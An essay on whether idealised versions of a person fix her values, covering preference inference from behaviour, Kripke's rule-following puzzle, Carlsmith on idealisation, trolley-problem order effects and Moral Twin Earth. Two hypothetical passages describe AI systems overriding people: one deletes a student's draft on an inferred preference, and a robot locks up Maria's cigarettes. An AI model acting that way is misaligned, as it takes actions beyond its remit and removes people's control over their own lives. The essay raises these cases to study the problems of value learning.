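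Alex may not mind. A thirsty person with several unlabelled bottles can rely on Bob without knowing what water is made of, and Alex could rely on her idealised self in the same way. But we can check Bob's verdicts in a laboratory, whereas we can check an idealised verdict only against the moral judgements we already have, and these are missing or disputed in the cases that trouble Alex. She would also need to know which agent to consult, because "Alex without her errors", unlike "Bob", might describe many different people, depending on what we count as an error.

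## Does the working of a mind fix one set of values?

Even a close look at Alex's mind may not show which of her judgements are errors, because people's behaviour depends on both what they value and how they act on it, and we can often explain the same behaviour by adjusting either one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work, expecting it to take two weeks, but he would have done the same if he had overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

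Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what people want from what they do. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a plan to build an AI that observes its user, infers the user's preferences and tries to satisfy them. If such an AI inferred that the student enjoys writing through the night, it might delete his draft so that he could spend another night writing.

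### Maria and her cigarettes

Suppose Maria says every evening that she should stop smoking, then lights a cigarette. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) would describe her with two functions, a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what she values by scoring each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy. Maria's own policy, π, lists what she would do in every situation she could face, so a planner and reward together fit her if p(R) = π.

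Let not smoking score 0. On one account, a cigarette gives Maria 3 points of pleasure now and costs her 5 points of health later, but she gives later costs only half their weight when she decides. Smoking then seems to be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so she smokes, though by her own values it is worth 3 − 5 = −2. On another account, she weighs everything correctly but minds the damage to her health less, so that smoking is worth 3 − 2 = 1. She says she should stop because she likes to sound responsible. Several stranger accounts fit too:

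| What Maria values | How she acts on it | Is smoking a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (3), and health more (−5 for damage) | Halves later effects, then picks the highest score | Yes |
| Pleasure (3), health a little (−2 for damage), and sounding responsible | Weighs everything fully and picks the highest score | No |
| The reverse of the first row: displeasure (−3 for pleasure) and ill health (5) | Halves later effects, then picks the lowest score | No, but only by luck |
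| Nothing | Does what she does regardless | No |
| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the highest immediate score | No |
| Avoiding exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the lowest immediate score | Yes, like everything else she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy if we choose the right planner. The proof takes one line and uses a planner that ignores the reward. They also use an earlier result to show that if we try to help Maria without assuming anything about her planner, whatever we do will be a serious mistake by some set of values that fits her behaviour. The loss by those values will be at least half the largest possible loss. They regard this as a case of Hume's is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward as the "ought".

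### Why not choose the simplest account?

Most of the table looks absurd, so it is natural to prefer the simplest account that fits. Scientists do something similar when several theories explain their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Any account that fits Maria lets us calculate her policy by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much simpler than the policy.
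2. "She values nothing and does this regardless" is just the policy with a line or two of code added. So are "she values doing exactly what she does" and its reverse.
3. These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
4. A sensible account has to contain more, because it must say which of Maria's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

Research cited in support of the fourth step found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people would have to include how much of each price came from the bias, which can't be worked out from the prices alone.

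The first three steps hold if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and there is some reason to doubt it. If Maria's brain contains goals and a process that pursues them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may contain them too, and a sensible account would need little else. But that would only make the sensible account about as simple as the absurd ones. The reversed account would also remain, since it adds only two minus signs. As in the permutation problem for Jackson's network, good and bad can swap places if everything connected with them swaps too.

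Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity, such as one that counts the program's running time. The absurd accounts scored well on those too.

### What would a simulation add?

A simulation of Maria would be much better than a recording of her life, because we could test it in as many situations as we liked. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same archive about a person, although she prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only the archive will have at least a 50% chance of error in one of them, because its chances of choosing the two actions can't add up to more than 1. A longer archive of the same kind wouldn't help, but a new test might, if she would respond to it differently in the two worlds.

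For example, we could offer simulated Maria a pill, in private, that removes her craving. If she takes it, this counts against the account that she is happy to smoke and only wants to sound responsible. A defender of that account could reply that she also likes to think of herself as someone who is trying to stop. The accounts in the last three rows of the table need no such repair, because they fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know what she would do in every situation, so even endless testing can't get around their theorem.

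The theorem is only about what Maria does, but a simulation might also let us see how she reaches her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the game. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand.

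Alice makes the same choice either way, but her reasoning differs. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below a half. If we could read Alice's program, we could tell which one she was running, as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really represented that. With a brain, we would have to work out the labels ourselves.

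Suppose we manage this for Maria and find one process that compares the long-term effects of her actions, and another that makes her reach for a cigarette when she sees an ashtray. If we switch off the second process, she stops smoking. It would be hard to claim that she values nothing, since part of her brain is plainly working towards something. But we still have to decide whether the second process interferes with her values or expresses one of them. The process that makes her smile when she sees her daughter may work in much the same way, and nobody would want to correct that.

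### Adding, quadding and caring about strangers

Saul Kripke raised a related problem about meaning in 1982, based on his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, your answer to "68 plus 57" should be 5. All the sums you have ever done fit both functions. The sceptic lets you appeal to any fact about your past behaviour or your mind to show that you meant addition.

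You might reply that you are disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone has asked. One difficulty is that your dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Another is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 plus 19 is 28. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some other function and his answer is correct.

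Values raise the same question in a less artificial way. Suppose Alex would always rather save ten strangers than two, but a simulation shows that she stops caring about the difference once the numbers reach about a million. Perhaps she values every life equally and can't imagine so many people. Or perhaps her concern for strangers really does have a limit. More tests would show exactly where she stops caring, but not whether stopping is an error.

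Asking what Alex would say under ideal conditions faces an objection that Kripke raised in the case of addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he replied that we have no idea what people would do if we stuffed extra matter into their brains, and that they might go insane. We could specify that they would still carry out their intention to add, but this assumes the fact we were looking for. Likewise, if we improve Alex's imagination until she can picture a million people, she may start caring about each of them, or she may become numb. We can't require that she stay true to what she really values unless we already know what that is.

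Simon Blackburn defended the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person who could add enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show she has the potential to be world champion. This is another reason to doubt that a greatly improved Alex could speak for the real one.

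Jared Warren suggests, more modestly, that what someone means depends on how she nearly always answers in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not, say, drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even then she could mean something other than addition and be answering wrongly. This objection seems rather strained for sums, because it is hard to believe that a clear-headed person would hardly ever do what she means to do. It is much easier to believe that Alex is clear-headed but mistaken when she treats one million lives and two million alike.

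Kripke's problem applies to meaning in general as well as to values, and he thought it would be intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. If something makes it true that you mean addition, perhaps the same kind of thing determines what Alex values. But the solution he found in Wittgenstein would be hard to extend to her values. It lets us say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Nearly all of us agree about 68 plus 57, but we disagree about how much people should give to strangers.

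### Lewis's tie-breakers

David Lewis thought we could rule out "quus" because some properties are more natural than others. Someone who adds keeps doing the same thing when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. Lewis wrote in 1983 that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so an interpreter should prefer adding if both fit.

Naturalness is more useful than a preference for short programs in ruling out the absurd accounts of Maria. Once we have her policy, we can describe "whatever Maria does" very briefly, but the things she does have little else in common, so it would be a very unnatural thing to value. Naturalness doesn't exclude the reversed account, since pain is as natural as pleasure, but Lewis's principle of charity does, because nothing in her life would explain a desire for illness.

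Critics of Lewis doubt that his idea of naturalness applies to mathematical functions. They also point out that we usually know what we mean without working out which interpretation is most natural. Using naturalness to identify values raises a further problem, because people often care about quite unnatural things. A woman who would forgive her brother anything, but not her sister, may simply value them differently. If we always preferred the tidier account, we would treat many of her attachments as mistakes.

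Charity also gives little help in choosing between the first two accounts of Maria, because an interpreter who runs every morning and one who smokes may each assume she shares their priorities.

### Can we trust regret?

Armstrong later looked for signals that might reveal what people want. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post about regret, he imagined someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If we assume that such statements are sincere, she prefers the sword. We still can't rule out that she wanted to hide this preference and is very bad at lying. But if she can also affect which present she gets, and she repeatedly tries to get the sword, the simplest explanation is that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Simplicity becomes useful here because the assumption that her statements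 are sincere has already ruled out many alternatives.

If Maria regrets her cigarettes every morning, the same assumption supports the view that smoking is a mistake by her own values. But she may also regret turning down a cigarette at her best friend's wedding. Armstrong noted that what people say about a present depends on who gave it, and a reader imagined somebody who regrets every choice, so that we could learn nothing from her regret. We would need to know when to trust regret, which would make the simple assumption complicated.

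We can't check the assumption against Maria's behaviour, because the accounts we use it to choose between all predict the same behaviour. Armstrong concluded that the assumption is part of how we define her values rather than a way of discovering them. In the next *Normative assumptions* post, he considered relying more generally on what people say, and observed that they sometimes lie or mislead.

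*Why we need a theory of human values* argues that these signals could also conflict in extreme situations, where people may do one thing, say they want another and regret a third. It says we shouldn't then ask which signal to follow, because there may be nothing fundamental that any of them tracks. A commenter replied that Christiano's proposal would let simulated people work out for themselves how to measure their values. This would leave the decision about Maria's craving to Maria, which seems fairer than leaving it to us. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so her decision might depend on how the issue came up.

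### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn someone's biases instead of relying on a programmer to guess them. Their simulated agents moved around small grids where some squares were good to reach and others bad. Some were short-sighted, for example, and others were too confident that their moves would succeed. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned and what each square was worth to them.

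Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the network needed some help. In one version, it first studied 7,000 cases in which the researchers told it what the squares were worth. In another, it started out planning like a perfect agent and then adjusted to fit the real ones. The researchers scored each method by how well someone would do by pursuing the values it inferred:

| What the method assumed | Share of the best possible score |
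|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent makes random errors, but usually picks better actions | 79.7% |
| We know what the agent values in some cases | 89.5% |
| The agent plans almost perfectly, with biases to learn | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well the agent plans | 2.6% |

The last method learned almost nothing about what the agents valued, yet it was better at predicting their actions. With overconfident agents, it predicted 72.8% of moves in new grids, compared with 63.7% for the network that had started as a perfect planner. A simulation of Alex could likewise predict her well and still be wrong about what she values, so accurate predictions alone are not a good reason to trust it.

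The agents were very simple, and each kept the same bias across all its tasks. The network's planning was also imprecise. When the researchers replaced it with an exact model of a perfect agent, the score for that agent was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that knew some of the values. Better networks should reduce the loss from imprecise planning, but they can't remove the need for an assumption.

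The method that uses known values might work for Maria. We can be confident that she doesn't want toothache. If she keeps postponing the dentist until her teeth hurt, she probably gives too little weight to future harm, and we could allow for this when we interpret her smoking. But we would be assuming that she decides about cigarettes the same way she decides about her teeth.

Biases can make it easier to infer what an agent values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent would move away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so we can't tell from its choice which one it prefers. An optimistic agent risks the hole to go for the larger reward, so if we know it is optimistic, we can learn its preference from what it does.

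### If we knew how someone decides

Recent mathematical work asks how much remains uncertain once we have settled how a person makes decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that even unlimited data about someone's behaviour can't distinguish a reward r from another reward, r′, of this form:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The function Φ assigns each situation any number we like, E takes the average over what might happen next, and β is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with this one.

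The added terms work like a refundable deposit. Suppose β is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a certain room and 0 everywhere else. Entering the room subtracts 9 points, and leaving it on the next step adds 10, which are worth 9 at the time of entering. The two cancel out, so the added terms never affect what the person does and we can't tell whether they are there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result, and adds that behaviour doesn't determine the value of things that never happen.

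This is harmless as long as the world keeps working the same way. If the door of the room jammed, the deposits might no longer cancel, and different actions could be best under the two rewards. That matters when we idealise someone, but simulation can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently different environments let us apply what we have learned to new ones, even if we can't identify the reward completely. With a simulation, we could create as many environments as we needed.

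We could also choose among the remaining rewards by preferring some kinds to others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy, and narrows them down using sparsity, a preference for rewards with few components. Sparsity may be a sensible preference for a robot with one job, but if Yudkowsky is right about how complicated our values are, it would be a bad way to choose between accounts of Alex.

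All these results depend on having the right model of how the person decides. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the method still produces a definite reward if the model is wrong, but that reward may not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that a reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For instance, a driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed may appear to dislike bridges.

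Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that people already act well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, they study how to infer what somebody wants while she is still learning how to get it. They prove that some methods will succeed if her learning follows certain patterns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Alex is presumably still learning too, but to rely on such a guarantee we would need to know that her learning follows one of those patterns.

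### Are the assumptions value judgements?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need "normative". They think people must share many of them, since we constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and our judgments often agree.

Some of these assumptions don't seem to be value judgements. Wanting something partly means tending to do what you think will get it. Someone who insisted that Maria wants the opposite of everything she pursues would be misusing the word "want", not disagreeing with us about how to live. The assumption that she treats cigarettes like dental appointments is a guess about her psychology, which we could investigate further. Together, assumptions like these might rule out most of the table.

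The first two rows are harder to separate. Two doctors could agree about every process in Maria's brain and everything she would say or regret, but disagree about whether her craving is one of her values or an obstacle to them. One might think we should judge a life by what the person wants when she is calm, while the other might see nothing wrong with living for the evenings. They seem to disagree about how to live, and more facts about Maria wouldn't necessarily settle that.

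Their answer would affect how we treat Maria. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot devoted to an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If it decided that Maria's craving was an obstacle, it might lock up her cigarettes. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which might give the robot a reason not to lock them up.

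Ku would settle the matter by Maria's own standards. If Maria regards her craving as an obstacle when she thinks about it carefully, that does seem more important than what either doctor thinks. We still have to decide that her considered opinion should outweigh what she does every evening. Most people would accept this, but it is a judgement about which part of her has authority, and we didn't learn it by examining her brain.

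Another approach is to encourage people to give answers that are easier to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences the way a chosen model assumes. If Alex were trained this way on moral questions, it would be hard to tell whether her values had changed or only how she expressed them.

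Sometimes we can help without deciding which account is true. A friend could offer to keep Maria's cigarettes at his house and give them back whenever she asked. If she values her health more than smoking, this might be enough to keep her from smoking that evening, and if she doesn't, she only has to take a short walk to get them. He would need to know what she really values only if he were thinking of refusing to give them back.

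## Would idealised versions of us agree?

Suppose somebody has solved these problems for Alex and has a correct list of what she values today. The list includes her family, honesty and the lives of strangers, but she has never decided how much each matters when they conflict. To answer her harder questions, the Empathic Metaethicist still has to work out what she would conclude if she knew more and thought for longer, and there may be several answers.

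Her conclusions might depend on the order in which she reads things, and even ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders. If she starts with a book that argues for treating everyone's interests equally, she may come to see her devotion to her brother as a bias, and read everything else in that light. If she starts with a memoir about caring for a sick brother, she may decide that impartial theories leave out something important. Even if she eventually reads the same books in both cases, she could end up with different views.

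They might also depend on how we improve her. Few people would object to giving her accurate information about poverty. But making her calmer might weaken her loyalty to her brother, while making her more empathetic might strengthen it. We can't work out from the list of her values how calm or empathetic she should be.

We would also have to decide when she should stop thinking. She might favour her brother after a year, strangers after ten years and her brother again after a thousand. We could wait until her view stops changing, but that might never happen, and if it did, it might only be because she had become stubborn.

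### A self the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these difficulties in a 2021 essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. He had been attracted to the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because she would value it after some process of idealisation. He thought this view would be easy to apply to Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in one place in its code. We could find out what Clippy values by reading the code, without idealising it at all. If we did make it cleverer, we could check that its goal stayed the same. People have no single place in their heads where their values are written. Idealisation is supposed to turn their jumble of attitudes into a coherent set of values, so there is no earlier set to check the result against.

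Carlsmith imagined Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with something like full information, which he thought might take a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines that are computing something people have no concept of. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The real Joe could create a world of puppies playing in the grass instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. If Galaxy Joe is the right idealisation, he is correct by definition. But the real Joe can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has only become alien to him.

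A less exotic example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too thinks it would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. If we distinguish brainwashing from eye-opening by treating persuasion as suspect when it would have worked whatever the message was, we also cast suspicion on children's attachment to their home towns, which forms in roughly this way. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few people regard that as brainwashing.

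Carlsmith found problems with each way he considered of identifying the right process. Full information may be the best standard that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between things she values for their own sake. We could use the process she currently favours, but she may be torn between several, and we would be making her opinion about processes immune to criticism. Someone who trusts a method of reflection might reasonably begin to doubt it when she learns that it would make her abandon her brother. Using whatever process she would approve of afterwards is no better, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

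He had a similar problem deciding where to stop. If ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, he wondered why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. It felt like a game of naming the largest number.

Carlsmith allowed that his possible selves might still agree about a lot, since hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. But he concluded no idealised self has the final say over what he should value. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject this self, even if every method of idealisation led to it. What the friend would become is a fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. Idealised selves can still be useful advisers, and Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself who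 can travel anywhere in space and time. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is.

This is a good answer to the friend, but it leaves open how Alex should choose among her advisers. If no standard applies to her choice, it is hard to see how it differs from tossing a coin. Carlsmith said he had no worked-out account of this, though he was fairly optimistic that there could be one. One reader of his essay suggested improving a person in small steps, with each version approving the next. That would prevent a sudden leap to Galaxy Joe, but many small steps could still change Alex a great deal, and different series of steps might produce different versions of her.

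Other people might think Alex should defer to her idealised selves anyway. If those selves all agree, she benefits from following them, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other and she has lost nothing. Another reader replied that deferring makes sense only for people unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose what she cares about most by following an arbitrary process.

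### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Nobody can test whether order would matter to an idealised person, but in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether it matters to experts. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants read familiar moral puzzles, including two versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. In both versions, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it.

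Most people think pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. Participants who read Push first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad, apparently because they condemned the pushing and then judged the diversion by the same standard. Those who read Switch first tended to accept the diversion and still object to the pushing. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

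At the end, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse, since his death is the means of saving the five. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that philosophers who had read Switch first were more likely to accept the doctrine. The difference was greater when the researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

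Something similar might happen to Alex with her books. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they considered the doctrine, and many had presumably known about it for years. But the order in which they read the cases seemed to influence whether they accepted the doctrine.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), to test whether expertise or careful thought would reduce bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others. Some participants read a version in which a lever drops the man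 through a trapdoor instead of one in which someone pushes him.

The study also included choices about saving lives. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless we act. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome in different words.

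| What philosophers did | Condition | Share | Other condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated pushing and switching the same (2012) | Switch first | 54% | Push first | 73% |
| Accepted double effect (2012) | Switch first | 62% | Push first | 46% |
| Accepted double effect after two pairs of cases (2012) | Both orders favoured telling cases apart | 70% | Both orders favoured treating cases alike | 28% |
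| Accepted double effect (2015) | Switch first | 59% | Push or trapdoor first | 62% |
| Chose the gamble (2015) | "Will be saved" | 32% | "Will die" | 79% |

Order still affected judgements of the individual cases in 2015. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average if they read about it first and 4.2 if they read about it second. The researchers found no sign that reflection reduced the effect, or that it was smaller for philosophers who said they were experts on these questions or already had stable opinions. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% when it came second.

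However, the order of the cases no longer detectably affected whether philosophers accepted double effect. The earlier effect was the result most like Alex and her books, so the evidence that order changes people's principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes their next answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that differences between the two questionnaires might explain the different results.

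Critics have questioned what these studies show. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that one case may teach us something relevant to the next, which would make it reasonable to change our answers. Regina Rini suggested that some of the philosophers in the 2012 study had no settled opinion about trolleys. Kauppinen, in *Who’s Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the use of thought experiments in ethics against sceptics who rely on results like these. Philosophers also usually meet a case in the middle of a long argument, not as one of two questions on a form. But *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the effects on experts.

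Order may also affect only some kinds of judgement. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that it changes only judgements of acts people normally accept, and only immediately after a case in which the act seems wrong. This fits the large change for diverting the boxcar. But in the 2015 study, pushing the man and dropping him through the trapdoor also got slightly milder ratings when they came second, so the pattern may have exceptions.

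An idealised Alex would have an advantage over these participants because she would know about order effects and could try to correct for them. She could ask two copies of herself to read the cases in opposite orders and compare their answers. But if one copy rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 and the other rated it 4.2, she would have to decide which to trust. Perhaps reading Push first reminds people how serious it is to kill someone, or perhaps it makes a reasonable act look worse than it is. She couldn't tell which explanation is right just from knowing that the order made a difference. She could take the average, but that assumes both copies were equally wrong.

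### Would different people agree?

Michael Smith expected different people's idealised selves to agree, at least about what anyone in a given situation has reason to do. Such agreement might seem even less likely if each person has many idealised selves. Smith had two main grounds for expecting agreement in *The Moral Problem*.

Smith had two grounds for expecting idealised versions of us to agree. The first was about the concept of a reason. If you say that Alex has a reason to tell her parents the truth and her brother says she hasn't, you seem to contradict each other, not just to report what each of your idealised selves would want. Smith thought that when we argue about reasons, we assume that fully rational people would all want the same thing in the same circumstances. The second ground was historical. People once disagreed deeply about slavery, and moral argument helped to end much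 of that disagreement. He thought that many remaining disputes persist because people defer to authorities, such as religious ones, instead of reasoning freely.

David Sobel argued in a 1999 paper that Smith had given no good reason to expect agreement. The point about concepts might still be true without agreement, since people can take false things for granted. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about, and our moral claims are not true.

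It is also unclear why becoming more rational should lead everyone to the same desires. Someone who cares about famine victims in her own country but not abroad could become consistent by caring about both groups or neither. Her choice will probably depend on what else she wants. Two people who start with different desires could each end up with a perfectly coherent set and still disagree.

Sharon Street has defended an extreme example of this, Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to torture people. He knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no desires that conflict with this one. Street thinks it may be almost impossible to imagine him fully, because real people who are cruel usually want other things as well. But if we do imagine him, she doesn't think we can accuse him of a mistake by his own standards. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop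 him.

Smith could reply that a fully rational person would see that other people's pain matters, but then rational people would agree only by definition. Caligula shows at most that some possible mind would disagree with us. The people Alex argues with are human, with similar brains and many of the same needs. Charles Darwin remarked in 1871 that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. We don't live like hive bees, so we have some hope of agreeing about matters such as slavery, even if we never agree about matters of taste such as ice cream.

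The blogger Scott Alexander compared moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland, then go off in different directions. The theories mostly agree on ordinary questions, so we find out that we follow different ones only when someone asks about an extreme case, such as what to do with unlimited power. Idealisation might take people far beyond ordinary questions, so their agreement about everyday cases is only weak evidence that their idealised selves would agree about everything.

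### Moral Twin Earth

If idealised people disagree, an analysis tied to each speaker's own values has trouble explaining ordinary moral arguments. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons showed this in the early 1990s with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", and most philosophers think that they are talking about XYZ when they use the word. So an Earth chemist who says "Water is H₂O" doesn't disagree with a Twin Earth chemist who says "Water isn't H₂O".

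Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet that differs from Earth morally. Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "right" ultimately follows properties that a consequentialist theory describes, so they call acts right because of their results. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do, and their use of "right" follows properties that a theory of duties describes. Both populations use the word to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another.

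Suppose a visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise to save two lives, and her host says it wouldn't. They seem to disagree about what to do, and would probably keep arguing even after reading a good dictionary. If "right" worked like "water", the dictionary would end the argument, because each would be speaking truly about a different property. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the two populations mean the same thing by "right" and have different beliefs about which acts are right.

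Their main target was the theory that "right" refers to whatever property regulates how people use the word. But the example raises a similar problem for the claim that "ought", when Alex says it, means what her idealised self would endorse. If her host's idealised self would endorse something different, Alex and her host could both be speaking truly. Yudkowsky's proposal to fix the reference of "right" to our actual values doesn't help, because people on Moral Twin Earth could fix it to theirs.

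A defender of the analysis can say that the visitor and her host disagree in attitude rather than in belief. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants have a real conflict, even if neither says anything false. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have suggested that people also argue about how to use a word. Two cooks who have tasted the same chilli and disagree about whether it is "spicy" may be arguing about how hot a dish has to be to count as spicy, which matters if they are about to serve it to guests.

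These replies explain why the argument doesn't stop, but they explain less well why each side thinks the other has said something false. Smith's theory explains that easily, because if all fully rational people would agree, there is one answer for both planets. But his theory depends on that agreement, which Sobel and Street doubt.

### What to say when the verdicts differ

We could respond to divergence in at least four ways, which are easier to compare with an example. Alex has $10,000. She would like to buy a piano, but her brother can't pay his rent, and a malaria charity could probably save two lives with the money. We ask three idealised versions of her, who all know the relevant facts, whether buying the piano would be wrong, and whether giving the money to her brother instead of the charity would be right.

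- Anna spends a year looking after her brother, then a year working in a malaria ward. She says that buying the piano would be wrong and giving the money to her brother would be right.
- Beth spends the same two years in the opposite order. She says that both would be wrong.
- Cleo has the same experiences as Anna, but we also make her strictly impartial. She agrees with Beth.

| Response | "Buying the piano is wrong" | "Giving the money to her brother is right" |
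|---|---|---|
| "Ought" is relative to the speaker | True when Alex says it | Depends on which version speaks for Alex |
| A claim is true only if all admissible idealisations agree, and otherwise false | True | False |
| Where they differ, there is no fact of the matter | True | Neither true nor false |
| The speaker decides | True if she accepts their shared verdict | True if she decides to follow Anna |

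Making "ought" relative to the speaker works best when two people disagree. If all of Alex's brother's idealised selves would approve of the gift and all of Alex's would reject it, we can say that it is right relative to him and wrong relative to her. The drawback, as Moral Twin Earth shows, is that the two no longer contradict each other. But here the disagreement is among Alex's own idealised selves, Anna, Beth and Cleo. Making the claim relative to one of them only restates her verdict, which Alex already knew.

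Requiring agreement gives Alex a clear answer about the piano. It also implies that giving the money to her brother isn't right, and since Anna approves of the gift, it isn't wrong either. Alex might conclude that she may do as she likes, which none of the three believes. Requiring agreement also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which idealisations to include. If we include Dora, who spent her two years at a conservatory and thinks Alex should buy the piano, buying it is no longer wrong.

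If there is no fact of the matter, Alex can't even conclude that she may do as she likes. Asking whether the gift is right would be like asking whether a man with rather little hair is bald. We can live with this vagueness about baldness because little depends on it and most men are clearly bald or clearly not. It would be much harder to accept if idealised people disagreed about most of the moral questions that trouble us, because moral words would then be no help in the cases where we need them. Taking a vote wouldn't solve the problem. Beth and Cleo outnumber Anna, but we could give Anna's side the majority by adding two more versions of her, one who starts the year with her brother a week earlier and one who starts it a week later.

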